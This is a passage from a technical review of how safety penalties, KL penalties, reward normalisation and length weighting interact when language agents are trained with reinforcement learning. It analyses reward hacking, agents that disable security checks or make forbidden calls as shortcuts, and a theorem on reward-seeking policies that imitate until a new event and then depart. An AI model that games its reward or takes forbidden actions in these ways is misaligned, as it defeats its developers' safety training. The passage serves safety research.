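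When the KL term is in the loss, normalisation divides only the reward by the group's standard deviation, which is equivalent to multiplying β by that standard deviation. If the runs differ only in whether they contain a violation, the standard deviation is 0.33c, so the effective β is a third of its stated value at c = 1 and 1.65 times its stated value at c = 5. Raising c from 1 to 5 increases the stated ratio of c to β fivefold, but the effective ratio stays at 3.02/β.

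Small differences in task score can weaken the KL term far more. If four clean runs score 0.50 and four score 0.51, the standard deviation is 0.005, and dividing by it has the same effect as making β 200 times smaller.

Tinker's formula avoids both effects. After centring, it adds a KL term equal to a coefficient times the difference between the average KL and the token's own KL, and it divides neither term. Training therefore uses the ratio of c to β that the developer chose.

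### When few groups contain a violation

A safety penalty can only have an effect in a group that contains a violation. If 1% of runs violate, a group of eight contains at least one violation 7.7% of the time. The table also shows batches of 16 such groups, or 128 runs.

| Share of runs that violate | Groups of 8 with a violation | Batches of 128 with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | almost all |
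| 1% | 7.7% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 12% |

The KL term acts in every group, but this matters less at the forbidden choice than the percentages suggest. When a policy that avoids the call 99% of the time samples the safe option, the gradients from both the reward and the KL term at that choice are only about a hundredth as large as when it samples the call. In clean groups, the KL pressure therefore comes mostly from the rest of the run. If that pressure weakens the safe behaviour through shared parameters, it can do so in every group, while the correction comes in only about one group in thirteen.

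Filtering can discard some of those corrections. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training web agents, skips groups in which all runs succeed or all fail. Its rewards contain no safety penalty, so such groups provide no training signal. A developer who added a penalty but still filtered on task success alone would discard every violation in groups where all eight runs succeed. At a 90% success rate, 43% of groups meet that condition. Thinking Machines Lab's filter compares total rewards, so it would keep these groups.

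Frequent violations cause the opposite problem. If all eight runs violate and earn the same task reward, subtracting the mean removes the penalty. When a policy violates in 90% of runs, all eight runs violate in 43% of groups.

### Normalising each reward separately

Several methods from 2026 normalise each reward before combining them. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a group of two runs with two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one run earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both. GDPO normalises the two rewards separately, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across the batch. Any reward weights apply after the first normalisation.

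Applied to the group with one violating success, this gives the following advantages before the batch rescaling, where w is the weight on safety:

clean success: 1 + 0.38w

clean failure: −1 + 0.38w

violating success: 1 − 2.65w

The gap between clean success and failure stays at 2 however large w is, so developers can raise w to strengthen safety without shrinking the task signal in the group. The gap between a clean and a violating success is 3.02w with one violator in the group, but would be 2w with four. The method therefore penalises a violation more heavily when fewer of the other runs share it, so w is not equivalent to the penalty c in the objective.

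Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling with rewards for correct calls and correct format. Averaged over five training runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% under GRPO. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Removing the division restores the stated weights, but a reward with a large range can then outweigh one with a small range.

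Separate weights did not always work as intended either. In mathematics training with a reward for short answers, Liu and colleagues found that cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. The safety equivalent would give the task reward only to runs without a violation, so a successful run with a violation would score the same as a failure, as it does when c = 1.

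Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested separate normalisation with actual safety constraints. Their method raises the weight λ on a constraint when violations exceed a target rate and lowers it when they fall below. They show that if the trainer combines the signals first and normalises afterwards, the constraint's effective weight is

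λ · (standard deviation of the cost) / (standard deviation of the combined signal)

and the task reward's weight changes in the same way. In the group with one violating success, raising c from 1 to 5 raises the effective weight on safety by only a factor of 1.6 and cuts the effective weight on the task by about two-thirds.

This distortion can make enforcement too strong or too weak. In a grid world with a 1% target for stepping on lava, normalising the combined signal drove violations almost to zero early in training, even though the learned weights stayed small. In a driving benchmark, the same approach put nearly all the weight on staying in the drivable area and still missed its target. The table compares both approaches on driving and on grade-school mathematics, where Girgis and colleagues treated correctness as a constraint and short answers as the goal.

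| Measure | Combined, then normalised | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the drivable area, real scenes | 88.7% | 92.8% |
| No at-fault collision, synthetic scenes | 81.0% | 85.3% |
| Overall driving score, real scenes | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Overall driving score, synthetic scenes | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| Progress along the route, real scenes | 0.868 | 0.796 |
| Correct answers in mathematics, 7B model | 73.1% | 88.7% |

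The safer drivers made less progress, as expected from a stronger constraint. A version of PPO with adaptive weights did slightly better on synthetic scenes (0.536) and in mathematics with the 7B model (89.1%), so these results do not require group methods with separate normalisation. The tasks were short, and none of the comparisons varied run length or the KL coefficient.

*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models inside a learned simulation, also combines separate normalisation with an adaptive weight. It argues that a fixed penalty makes the result depend on a hand-picked number and can still favour high-reward runs that exceed the safety budget.

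In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to talk with simulated dementia patients and leave safety out of the normalisation. A conversation with no safety violation keeps its normalised advantage, while one with a violation gets −λ at every turn, however well it did otherwise. The KL term is in the loss, so the ratio of λ to β does not depend on the rest of the group. If every conversation in a group has a violation, all of them still get −λ.

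Song and colleagues state that any violating conversation then ranks below any clean one in its group. This is guaranteed only if λ exceeds 5, because a clean conversation's advantage is the sum of five other rewards, each a rank between −1 and 1, and can be as low as −5. The fixed value also pushes down every turn of a violating conversation, including the harmless ones, with no compensating increase for clean conversations.

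### How much a long run counts

Many agent trainers store each turn as a separate training example to keep the context short. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) studied how this changes the weight of long runs. In one pair of runs on the same ALFWorld task, a success took 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, while a failure took 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. With equal weight per token, the failure accounts for 79.5% of the training objective. If the code also calculates the group mean and standard deviation over turns, the failure enters those statistics 50 times and the success 14 times.

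Their method corrects the two effects separately. Outcome Alignment counts each run once in the mean and standard deviation. Mass Alignment averages within each run and then across runs, so every run has equal weight, as in the original GRPO formula. The table gives the final success rates in their main experiments.

| Test | Baseline | Outcome Alignment | Mass Alignment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
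| ALFWorld, 1.5B model | 73.4% | 38.3% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| ALFWorld, 3B model | 74.2% | 61.7% | 77.3% | 81.2% |
| WebShop, 1.5B model | 65.6% | 58.6% | 52.3% | 70.3% |
| WebShop, 3B model | 64.8% | not tested | not tested | 57.0% |
| WebShop with a modified reward, 3B model | 64.8% | 62.5% | 66.4% | 73.4% |

Using both corrections together helped on ALFWorld, where failures often run to the 50-turn limit. On ordinary WebShop, where successes and failures have similar lengths, the smaller model improved and the larger one got worse. Each result in the table comes from a single training run. In repeats with two new seeds, the combined method raised the success rate from 70.3% to 86.3% for the 3B model on ALFWorld and from 47.3% to 58.2% for the 1.5B model on WebShop. The WebShop baseline was 18 points lower in the repeats than in the main experiment, though the validation settings also differed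 slightly. The ALFWorld gain looks reliable, but differences of a few points on WebShop could easily be noise.

The arithmetic plausibly explains the large drop from Outcome Alignment alone. In the pair above, statistics over turns give the success an advantage of 1.89 and the failure −0.53. Multiplied by 14 and 50 turns, these balance exactly. Counting each run once changes the advantages to +1 and −1, but if the failure still has 50 turns' worth of weight, it now counts 3.6 times as much as the success. The training curves fit this explanation. With Outcome Alignment alone, the average policy loss was positive, a sign that negative advantages carried more weight. With both corrections, it stayed near zero.

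Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call this imbalance sign-length coupling. When every token has equal weight, the update is proportional to

T₊ · (average push from positive runs) − T₋ · (average push from negative runs)

where T₊ and T₋ are the average lengths of runs with positive and negative advantages. If the negative runs are longer, the update discourages more than it encourages. Equal weight per run removes the coupling but gives each token in a long run less influence.

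Huang and colleagues' alternative averages over tokens separately within the positive runs and the negative runs, then weights the two averages by the number of runs in each set. They compared it with both standard rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. Final accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher than under the better standard rule in one of the four settings, and within 0.3 points of it in the other three. The main benefit may therefore be that developers need not know in advance which standard rule suits their model.

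Bai and colleagues, by contrast, wanted long failures to count for more. Their agents browse websites from screenshots, and at the start of training, failed runs averaged 12.5 steps and successful runs 5.1. The standard multi-step rule divides each run's contribution by its number of steps, which made the penalty on each step of a failure about 2.4 times weaker. The agents' runs became longer, and their notes to themselves grew with every step.

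Bai and colleagues replaced the number of steps with a constant 10 for every run. According to AsyncWebRL's *Algorithm Design* page, the code divides the normalised reward by 10 at each step and then averages over all tokens in the batch, so every token has equal weight. Success rates stayed about the same, but runs and individual responses became shorter. Doubling the step limits under the old rule made the notes grow further, which supports the proposed cause. Each configuration had one training run. The experiments had no KL term, so they don't show how a KL penalty would interact with the change.

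### When violating runs are shorter or longer

The difference in length that matters for safety is between violating and clean runs, and violating runs could be shorter or longer. An agent that disables a security check may finish early, and violating runs are also short if the environment stops them at the violation. They may be longer if the agent tries a forbidden command only after many legitimate attempts have failed.

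Suppose one run in a group of eight contains a safety violation, all runs earn the same task reward, and every turn has the same number of tokens. The table shows how much of the group's weight falls on the violating run and on the turn where the violation occurs.

| Lengths | Weighting rule | Violating run | Forbidden turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating run 14 turns, clean runs 50 | Equal per run | 12.5% | 0.89% |
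| Violating run 14 turns, clean runs 50 | Equal per token | 3.8% | 0.27% |
| Violating run 50 turns, clean runs 14 | Equal per run | 12.5% | 0.25% |
| Violating run 50 turns, clean runs 14 | Equal per token | 33.8% | 0.68% |

When violations are shortcuts, giving each run equal weight puts about three times as much weight on the forbidden turn as giving each token equal weight. When violating runs are long, giving each token equal weight puts 2.7 times as much weight on that turn as giving each run equal weight. If divergence per token is about the same in all runs, the average KL term is the same under both rules, so the choice of rule shifts the balance between safety and KL by the same factors. The ratio of the safety penalty to the KL penalty at each token stays the same, but the tokens that carry the safety penalty get a larger or smaller share of the batch's total weight.

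When violating runs are long, equal weight per token gives a third of the group's weight a negative advantage, mostly on turns that contain no violation. This could teach the agent to keep its runs short as well as to avoid the forbidden call. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the opposite incentive under equal weight per run, where long incorrect responses are penalised less per token and the model comes to favour longer responses when it is wrong. A violating agent would similarly be penalised less per token in a longer run.

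Calculating the group's statistics over turns would partly offset these differences. The violator's advantage would become −5.0 when its run is short and −1.4 when it is long, instead of −2.65 in both cases. Outcome Alignment removes this compensation, so a trainer who corrects the statistics but not the weights could weaken the penalty on short violations.

Balanced Aggregation treats a violation like any other negative result. In the earlier group with four clean failures and one violating success, a penalty of 1 puts all five runs in the negative set. If the failures last 50 turns each and the violating run lasts 14, the violation gets 6.5% of that set's weight, instead of the 20% it would get if each run counted equally. A penalty of 5 moves the failures into the positive set. If the clean successes last 14 turns each, the failures would receive about a third of the total positive push.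 Averaging violating runs as a third set, separate from ordinary failures, would keep long failures from reducing the weight on short violations.

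## Alternatives to a uniform per-token penalty

A uniform penalty applies the same β to each nat of divergence, wherever in a run it occurs. A trainer can instead cap the total divergence of a run, penalize divergence less at some tokens or turns than at others, or constrain which situations the agent reaches. None of the experiments in this section included a fixed safety penalty, so the effects on c given here are calculated. For example, a cap on total divergence can leave some violations that no value of c will prevent.

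### A budget for the whole run

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) switched from a penalty to a budget in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* after failing to find a workable β. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, played the student and also served as the reference model. After each student reply, a small sentiment model gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded.

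With a constant penalty and a low β, the agent eventually found a strategy whose reward far exceeded the penalty, but a β high enough to prevent this kept it from starting to learn. The optimal-policy formula suggests why few values in between may work. Suppose one strategy adds 15 to the total reward, and the reference model would follow it with probability e⁻¹⁵, or about once in 3 million runs. The optimal policy follows it with odds of exp(15/β − 15).

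| KL coefficient β | Runs that use the strategy | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.06 |
| 1.1 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 6.8 |
| 0.9 | 84% | 12.2 |
| 0.8 | 98% | 14.5 |

Halving β takes the strategy from very rare to almost universal. A β of 1.5 prevents it but also discourages small early improvements that add less than 1.5 to the reward per nat of divergence. With deterministic tools, every KL budget has the same optimal policy as some value of β. But a budget lets the developer set the divergence directly, which is useful when a tiny change in β would change the divergence by several nats.

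Cohen and colleagues built the KL budget into the agent. At each token, a small network outputs a new distribution over next tokens and a fraction of the remaining budget to use. The code then uses binary search to mix the new distribution with the reference model's so that the mixture has the allotted KL divergence. After sampling a token, it subtracts that token's log-ratio from the budget. The total budget rose gradually from zero over the first half of training.

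With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Silence also let the agent fit many replies into a 256-token conversation, and it learned to use single line breaks instead of double ones to fit in more. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript had established the pattern, the reference model continued it, so further silence added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the agent could not force silence every time, but it used most of its budget trying.

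As a judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the reference model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps silent in this way. Their explanation is that a model imitating people gives simple, odd behaviour more probability than people do, and reinforcement learning steers the agent towards that behaviour.

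Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence allowed per token. Silent replies were about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the divergence per token is low, and they advise developers to look at the total divergence instead.

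The reward in this experiment grew with the number of replies, but the switch to silence added most of its KL only once. With a constant β, doubling the length would roughly double the gain from switching and leave the KL penalty almost unchanged. An agent rewarded only once, at the end of its run, would not have this extra incentive to switch. The evidence also comes from only three training runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent earned too little reward. Both budgets were far below the 228 nats that Zhu and colleagues measured in trained terminal agents in 2026.

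With a KL budget, the reward has no KL term, so the safety penalty c no longer has to outweigh accumulated divergence. Instead, the agent has to divide a limited number of nats between safety and task performance. If clean behaviour requires more nats than the budget allows, no value of c can produce it. The table shows the highest possible share of clean runs when the agent uses its entire budget on safety and the reference model commits a violation half the time at each of several independent decisions.

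| Risky decisions | Nats needed to stay clean | Clean runs with 10 nats | Clean runs with 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 13.9 | 76% | 100% |
| 40 | 27.7 | 38% | 74% |
| 80 | 55.5 | 19% | 37% |

A budget that grows with the number of risky decisions would avoid this limit. The order of events also matters, because an agent that uses up its budget on the task early in a run has to behave like the reference model for the rest of it, even where that model is unsafe.

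### Cheap departures after a new event

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the divergence needed for near-maximal reward can have an upper bound that does not depend on how much of the run remains. The theorem concerns an idealised reference model that predicts a trusted person's actions by averaging over all possible computer programs. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs start with more weight.

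Suppose that something happens for the first time in the agent's history. For each program in the average, there is a longer program that makes identical predictions until that event and then acts to obtain near-maximal reward. Past data cannot tell the two apart, because they predicted it equally well. If the addition takes Δ bits, the modified programs together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The reward-seeking policy therefore diverges from the reference model by at most

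Δ · ln 2 nats

over the whole remaining run. (The published bound divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which makes it looser but still true.) The Δ bits describe the reward function, the new event, a number that combines the target reward with the probability of the history so far, and some fixed code.

More training data helps very little, because it only rules out events that have already happened. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could imitate the reference model with no KL penalty until such an event and then switch. The KL penalty for switching would be at most β·Δ·ln 2, so in a long run with rewards at every step, deterring a violation might depend mostly on c.

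The bound may still be large. If Δ were 1,000 bits (693 nats), the penalty at a β of 0.01 would be 6.9, which exceeds the reward for a task worth 1. The part of Δ that depends on the history is also hard to estimate. No computer can run the idealised model exactly, and the theorem shows that a low-divergence policy exists but not that training would find it. The silent teacher example supports one step of the argument, that reinforcement learning can steer an imitative model into a simple pattern at low divergence, but it does not show that reward-seeking strategies are simple in general.

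Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of the trusted person that still fits the data well. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall. If the correct model is among those considered, any action the trusted person would never take gets a probability of zero, so an agent with a finite divergence budget can never take it. This guarantee holds for runs of any length, but the paper offers no practical way to compute such a model.

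### Adjusting β to reach a target

A controller aims for a chosen divergence by changing β during training. After each batch, a typical controller updates it as

β ← β · (1 + 0.1·e)

where e is the relative gap between measured and target divergence, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. Each update can therefore change β by at most 2%. In the example with the strategy worth 15, raising β from 0.8 to 1.5 would take at least 32 batches. The agent could keep using the strategy for much of that time, whereas a built-in budget would limit it immediately.

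The target can apply to each token or to the whole run. A target of 0.01 nats per token allows 5 nats in a 500-token run and 500 nats in a 50,000-token run. A target of 5 nats per run allows 5 nats in both, or 0.0001 nats per token in the longer run.

These targets imply very different values of β. If a task is worth up to 1 and c = 1, the earlier limit on the KL penalty at the optimum means that β can be at most 2/D for a divergence of D nats, which is 0.4 for 5 nats and 0.004 for 500. At β = 0.004, a safety penalty of 1 is extremely strong, but the KL penalty does little to keep the rest of the agent's behavior close to the reference model. At β = 0.4, the same safety penalty reduces the odds of a violation only about twelvefold, given equal task reward.

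A controller thus changes the strength of a safety penalty even when the developer leaves c alone. If β rises from 0.05 to 0.2, a penalty of 1 goes from reducing the odds of a violation by a factor of almost 500 million to reducing them by a factor of about 150. One solution is to adjust c along with β:

c = g + 10·β

where g is the largest possible difference in task reward between a violating run and a clean one. At the optimum, with deterministic tools, this cuts the odds of a violation at least 22,000-fold relative to the reference model, whatever value the controller chooses for β.

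A controller that relies on averages can set β badly when runs differ in length. For example, a batch meets a target of 10 nats per run if half of its runs diverge by 1 nat and half by 19. With a per-token target, padding the run with routine text also lowers the measured average, so the controller lowers β and the agent can diverge further at important tokens.

### Charging less where the reference model is unsure

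Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, reduce the penalty at tokens where the reference model is uncertain. They multiply each token's KL term by

( (H_max − H) / H_max )ᵏ

where H is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution and H_max is the entropy if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. The weight is 1 when the reference model is certain and 0 when all tokens are equally likely. The exponent k sets how quickly it falls in between.

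The idea came from an experiment in which Vassoyan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers of up to a certain length by writing out the steps. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on slightly longer numbers. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", mostly at points where the model tended to treat a number as shorter than it was. A mistake at one of these tokens always led to a wrong answer, and the pre-trained model's predictions were much less certain there than elsewhere.

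In the main comparison, a model trained on numbers of up to seven digits had to learn eight-digit addition. It learned significantly better with the weighted penalty than with the standard one, over a wide range of exponents. The probability of the right choice at the critical tokens rose and stayed high under the weighted penalty, but often fell back to its starting level under the standard one. The test used one arithmetic task and an 85-million-parameter model, so it is only weak evidence about agents.

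A forbidden tool call could count as a critical token if the reference model assigns similar probabilities to making the call and not making it. The next table gives the weight for a choice between two tokens in a vocabulary of 150,000, a realistic size for a current language model.

| Reference model's chance of the forbidden token | Weight at k = 1 | Weight at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.05 |
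| 10% or 90% | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.995 | 0.79 |

With such a large vocabulary, even a balanced choice is far from maximum entropy, so an exponent of 1 exempts almost nothing. A high exponent largely exempts the balanced choice but keeps most of the penalty where the reference model is confident. This protects the reference model's confident habits, whether they are safe or unsafe. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting does not deal with an overconfident model.

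Exemption also makes the policy more sensitive to differences in reward. Weighting the KL penalty by 0.05 at a decision has the same effect there as dividing β by 20. Suppose the reference model is evenly split, β is 0.1, and a violation gains 1 in task reward but incurs a safety penalty of c. With c = 0.9, the optimal policy violates 73% of the time under the full KL penalty and practically always under the weighted one. With c = 1.1, those rates fall to 27% and practically zero. A small error in setting c therefore matters more at an exempted token.

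The full KL penalty on a single choice is small, but exempting uncertain tokens could reduce the penalty more on a long, safe workaround that contains many of them. The weighted terms still add up, so the total can keep growing with the length of the run. If the agent chooses a tool call while reasoning, the uncertain token comes before the call, and the call's own tokens keep nearly their full weight.

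### Giving turns equal weight

A trainer can also weight divergence by turn. Zhou and colleagues designed TurnOPD to shift some of the KL loss in distillation from early turns to later ones. In a run of T turns and N tokens, a turn with n tokens gets the weight

(1 − α)·n/N + α/T

α is 0 at the start of training, so every token counts equally. By the end, α has risen to 1, and every turn counts equally regardless of its length in tokens.

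TurnOPD also shortens runs by limiting the number of turns, based on an estimate of where in a run the KL signal is centred. Periodic full-length runs keep this limit high enough to include about 80% of successful runs. The table compares TurnOPD with ordinary distillation after 100 training steps.

| Task and student size | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, TurnOPD | Hours, ordinary | Hours, TurnOPD |
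|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.7B | 83.0% | 86.3% | 4.42 | 1.93 |
| ALFWorld, 4B | 91.8% | 92.2% | 2.86 | 2.16 |
| Multi-hop search, 2B | 47.8% | 47.2% | 4.45 | 2.94 |
| WebShop, 1.7B | 81.7% | 82.8% | 1.57 | 1.24 |

On ALFWorld with the smaller student, the new turn weights alone raised accuracy to 85.1%, while shorter runs alone gave 82.8% but saved more time. Weighting all turns equally from the start gave 85.0%, so changing the weights gradually made little difference to final accuracy. Late in training, the deepest third of turns accounted for 28% of the KL loss with the new weights, compared with about 1% under ordinary distillation.

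A KL penalty pulls an agent back towards its starting point, whereas the KL term in distillation pulls the student towards a better model, so putting more weight on late turns would preserve more of the agent's old behaviour there. Weighting by turn would also put much more weight on tokens in short turns. In a run with 49 turns of 1,000 tokens and one turn of 30 tokens, equal turn weights make each token in the short turn count about 33 times as much as under equal token weights. If the short turn contains a forbidden call, the KL penalty would pull about 33 times as hard towards the reference model's behaviour there. Applying the same weights to the advantage would strengthen the safety signal equally, leaving the balance between the two unchanged at that token.

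Shortening runs is riskier for an agent trained on a final reward than for a student trained by distillation. The student gets feedback at every token, so it can learn from an unfinished run. The agent may get no feedback from a run that the trainer cuts off, and a violation that would have come after the cutoff never incurs the fixed safety penalty c.

### Constraining the situations an agent reaches

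Small changes in an agent's actions can lead to very different situations, or states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a policy that controls insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient. If the policy usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy, each action stays close to the reference, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore constrains the occupancy measure, the share of time an agent spends in each state taking each action.

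Their measure of difference is the χ² divergence. It is the average, over the situations and actions the policy encounters, of

μ_π / μ_ref − 1

where μ_π and μ_ref are the shares under the policy and the reference policy. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when the policy spends time in situations that the reference policy rarely reaches.

The purpose is to limit reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured reward at the expense of what the designers wanted. Suppose that the measured (proxy) reward and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

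true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) ]

with both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. For r = 0.6, a χ² divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.17. They also prove that a penalty on action distributions alone cannot give this kind of guarantee in general.

The occupancy measure has no simple formula in most environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and converted its output into a penalty in the reward. They compared this with penalties on actions in four simulated environments. Each figure is the median true reward over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each method.

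| Environment | Reference policy | No constraint | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The KL penalty on actions prevented the worst outcomes in all four tasks, but it barely improved on the reference policy in the pandemic task and did not improve on it in insulin dosing. The occupancy constraint improved on the reference policy in every task. A developer who cannot measure the true reward might not find the best coefficient, though the occupancy constraint also tended to work over a wider range of coefficients.

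In a fifth test, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chat model. If a whole response counts as one action, constraining occupancy is the same as constraining actions, so this test compared only χ² and KL divergence. The χ² version scored 16.94 and the KL version 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between the KL training runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expected occupancy and action constraints to differ once developers trained agents over many turns.

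For a language agent, much depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the entire context, two runs never meet again after their text differs. The occupancy ratio at token t is then the exponential of all the log-ratios so far, and the KL divergence between occupancy measures in a run of T tokens is

(1/T) · Σₜ (T − t + 1) · KLₜ

where KLₜ is the expected divergence at token t. This is still a sum over tokens, with more weight on early ones. At a steady 0.01 nats per token, a 50,000-token run gives about 250 nats, half of the ordinary total. The χ² divergence is always at least exp(KL) − 1, which here exceeds 10¹⁰⁸ and would be useless as a penalty.

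A coarser description of the state, such as which files exist and which accounts are open, would let different runs share states. Even then, a fixed safety penalty c could weaken relative to the divergence penalty as runs get longer. Suppose a forbidden call is possible at one step in a run of T steps, and the policy cuts the chance of making it from 50% to 1% but otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The square root of the χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues use as the penalty, rises from 0 to about 0.98/√T, while the average reward per step rises by only 0.49·c/T. With c = 1, the safer behaviour is worthwhile only if the coefficient on the divergence penalty is below 0.5/√T, which is 0.05 for 100 steps and 0.005 for 10,000. This effect largely disappears if the policy already differs substantially from the reference elsewhere, because the increase in the divergence penalty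 from the safer behaviour then also shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

### A retest that often found no workable coefficient

In June 2026, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested the occupancy constraint in four grid worlds. They compared a safe but limited reference policy, a policy that exploited a flaw in the reward, and a good policy trained on the true reward. They then asked whether any coefficient would rank the good policy above the other two. For a flaw-exploiting policy that diverges more than the good one, the coefficient has to satisfy

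(J_hack − J_good) / (D_hack − D_good) < coefficient < (J_good − J_ref) / D_good

where J is measured reward and D is divergence from the reference policy. The lower limit makes exploiting the flaw unprofitable, and the upper limit leaves room for genuine improvement. The table shows the share of ten training seeds for which a workable coefficient existed. The agents estimate a value for each action, and the near-greedy policies take the highest-valued action except for random moves 5% of the time, while the softmax policies choose more randomly.

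| Grid world | Softmax, √χ² | Softmax, KL | Near-greedy, √χ² | Near-greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test ranked existing policies and did not train new ones under the constraint. Training might find a compromise that beats the reference policy without matching the good one, which could explain why Laidlaw and colleagues succeeded on a similar tomato-watering task. Opryshko and colleagues also presented a rival method, which screens each new experience by predicting how learning from it would change the policy. Still, their inequality identifies a real weakness, which is that no coefficient works when a highly rewarding exploit needs little extra divergence.

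A fixed safety penalty could help if a monitor can detect the exploit. Suppose the reference policy earns 0, the good policy earns 2 at a divergence of 1, and the exploit earns 10 at a divergence of 2. The KL coefficient would have to be above 8 for the good policy to beat the exploit, but below 2 for it to beat the reference policy, so no coefficient works. Subtracting a safety penalty of 7 from the exploit's reward reduces the lower limit from 8 to 1, so any coefficient between 1 and 2 works.

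### Occupancy constraints for language agents

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, applied an occupancy constraint to language agents in a method called DMPO. It extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of examples and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, measured against a reference model. DMPO compares whole trajectories and normalises each for its length. After these changes, the log-ratio of turn t, counting from 0, gets the weight

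γᵗ · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γᵀ)

where T is the number of turns and γ is a discount factor. As γ approaches 1, this becomes (T − t)/T, the same falling pattern as in the occupancy formula for full contexts. In practice, DMPO therefore constrains actions with turn-dependent weights, and no separate network has to estimate which states the agent visits. The table gives the weights for a 50-turn run.

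| Discount factor γ | First turn | 11th turn | 41st turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Approaching 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The total weight still depends on length after length normalisation. In a long run, the weights sum to about 10 at γ = 0.9, but as γ approaches 1 they sum to about half the number of turns.

Shi and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text environment for elementary science experiments. When the dispreferred examples included repetitive or meaningless runs, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. With cleaner examples, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 0.685 for a method that repeatedly collects new examples and trains on them with DPO. On WebShop, DMPO scored 0.701 and the other method 0.698.

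In a separate test on ScienceWorld, DPO's performance fell quickly as the dispreferred runs grew longer, while DMPO's held up. Shi and colleagues attribute this to length normalisation, though the discount also reduces the influence of late, noisy turns. They acknowledge that language agents may be unable to reach the optimum under their occupancy constraint, because each state contains the history that led to it.

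DMPO has no fixed penalty c. A developer would express a safety rule by labelling the violating run as dispreferred, and the label is the same for a minor violation and a catastrophic one. DMPO also gives later turns less weight. At γ = 0.9, a forbidden call in the 41st of 50 turns has about a hundredth of the weight of one in the first turn, so an agent could learn little about dangerous actions near the end of a task, such as deploying code or deleting files. Most of the agent training from 2025 and 2026 discussed earlier samples new runs during training with GRPO or related methods, which do not discount late violations in this way.

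## When the reference model is the source of safe behaviour

The KL term works against a safety penalty when it pulls the policy back towards a reference model that commits violations. If the reference model already behaves safely, the same pull resists unsafe shortcuts that the task reward favours. Suppose a violation raises the task reward by g and the trainer subtracts c for it. The earlier formula for the odds of a violation at the optimum then becomes

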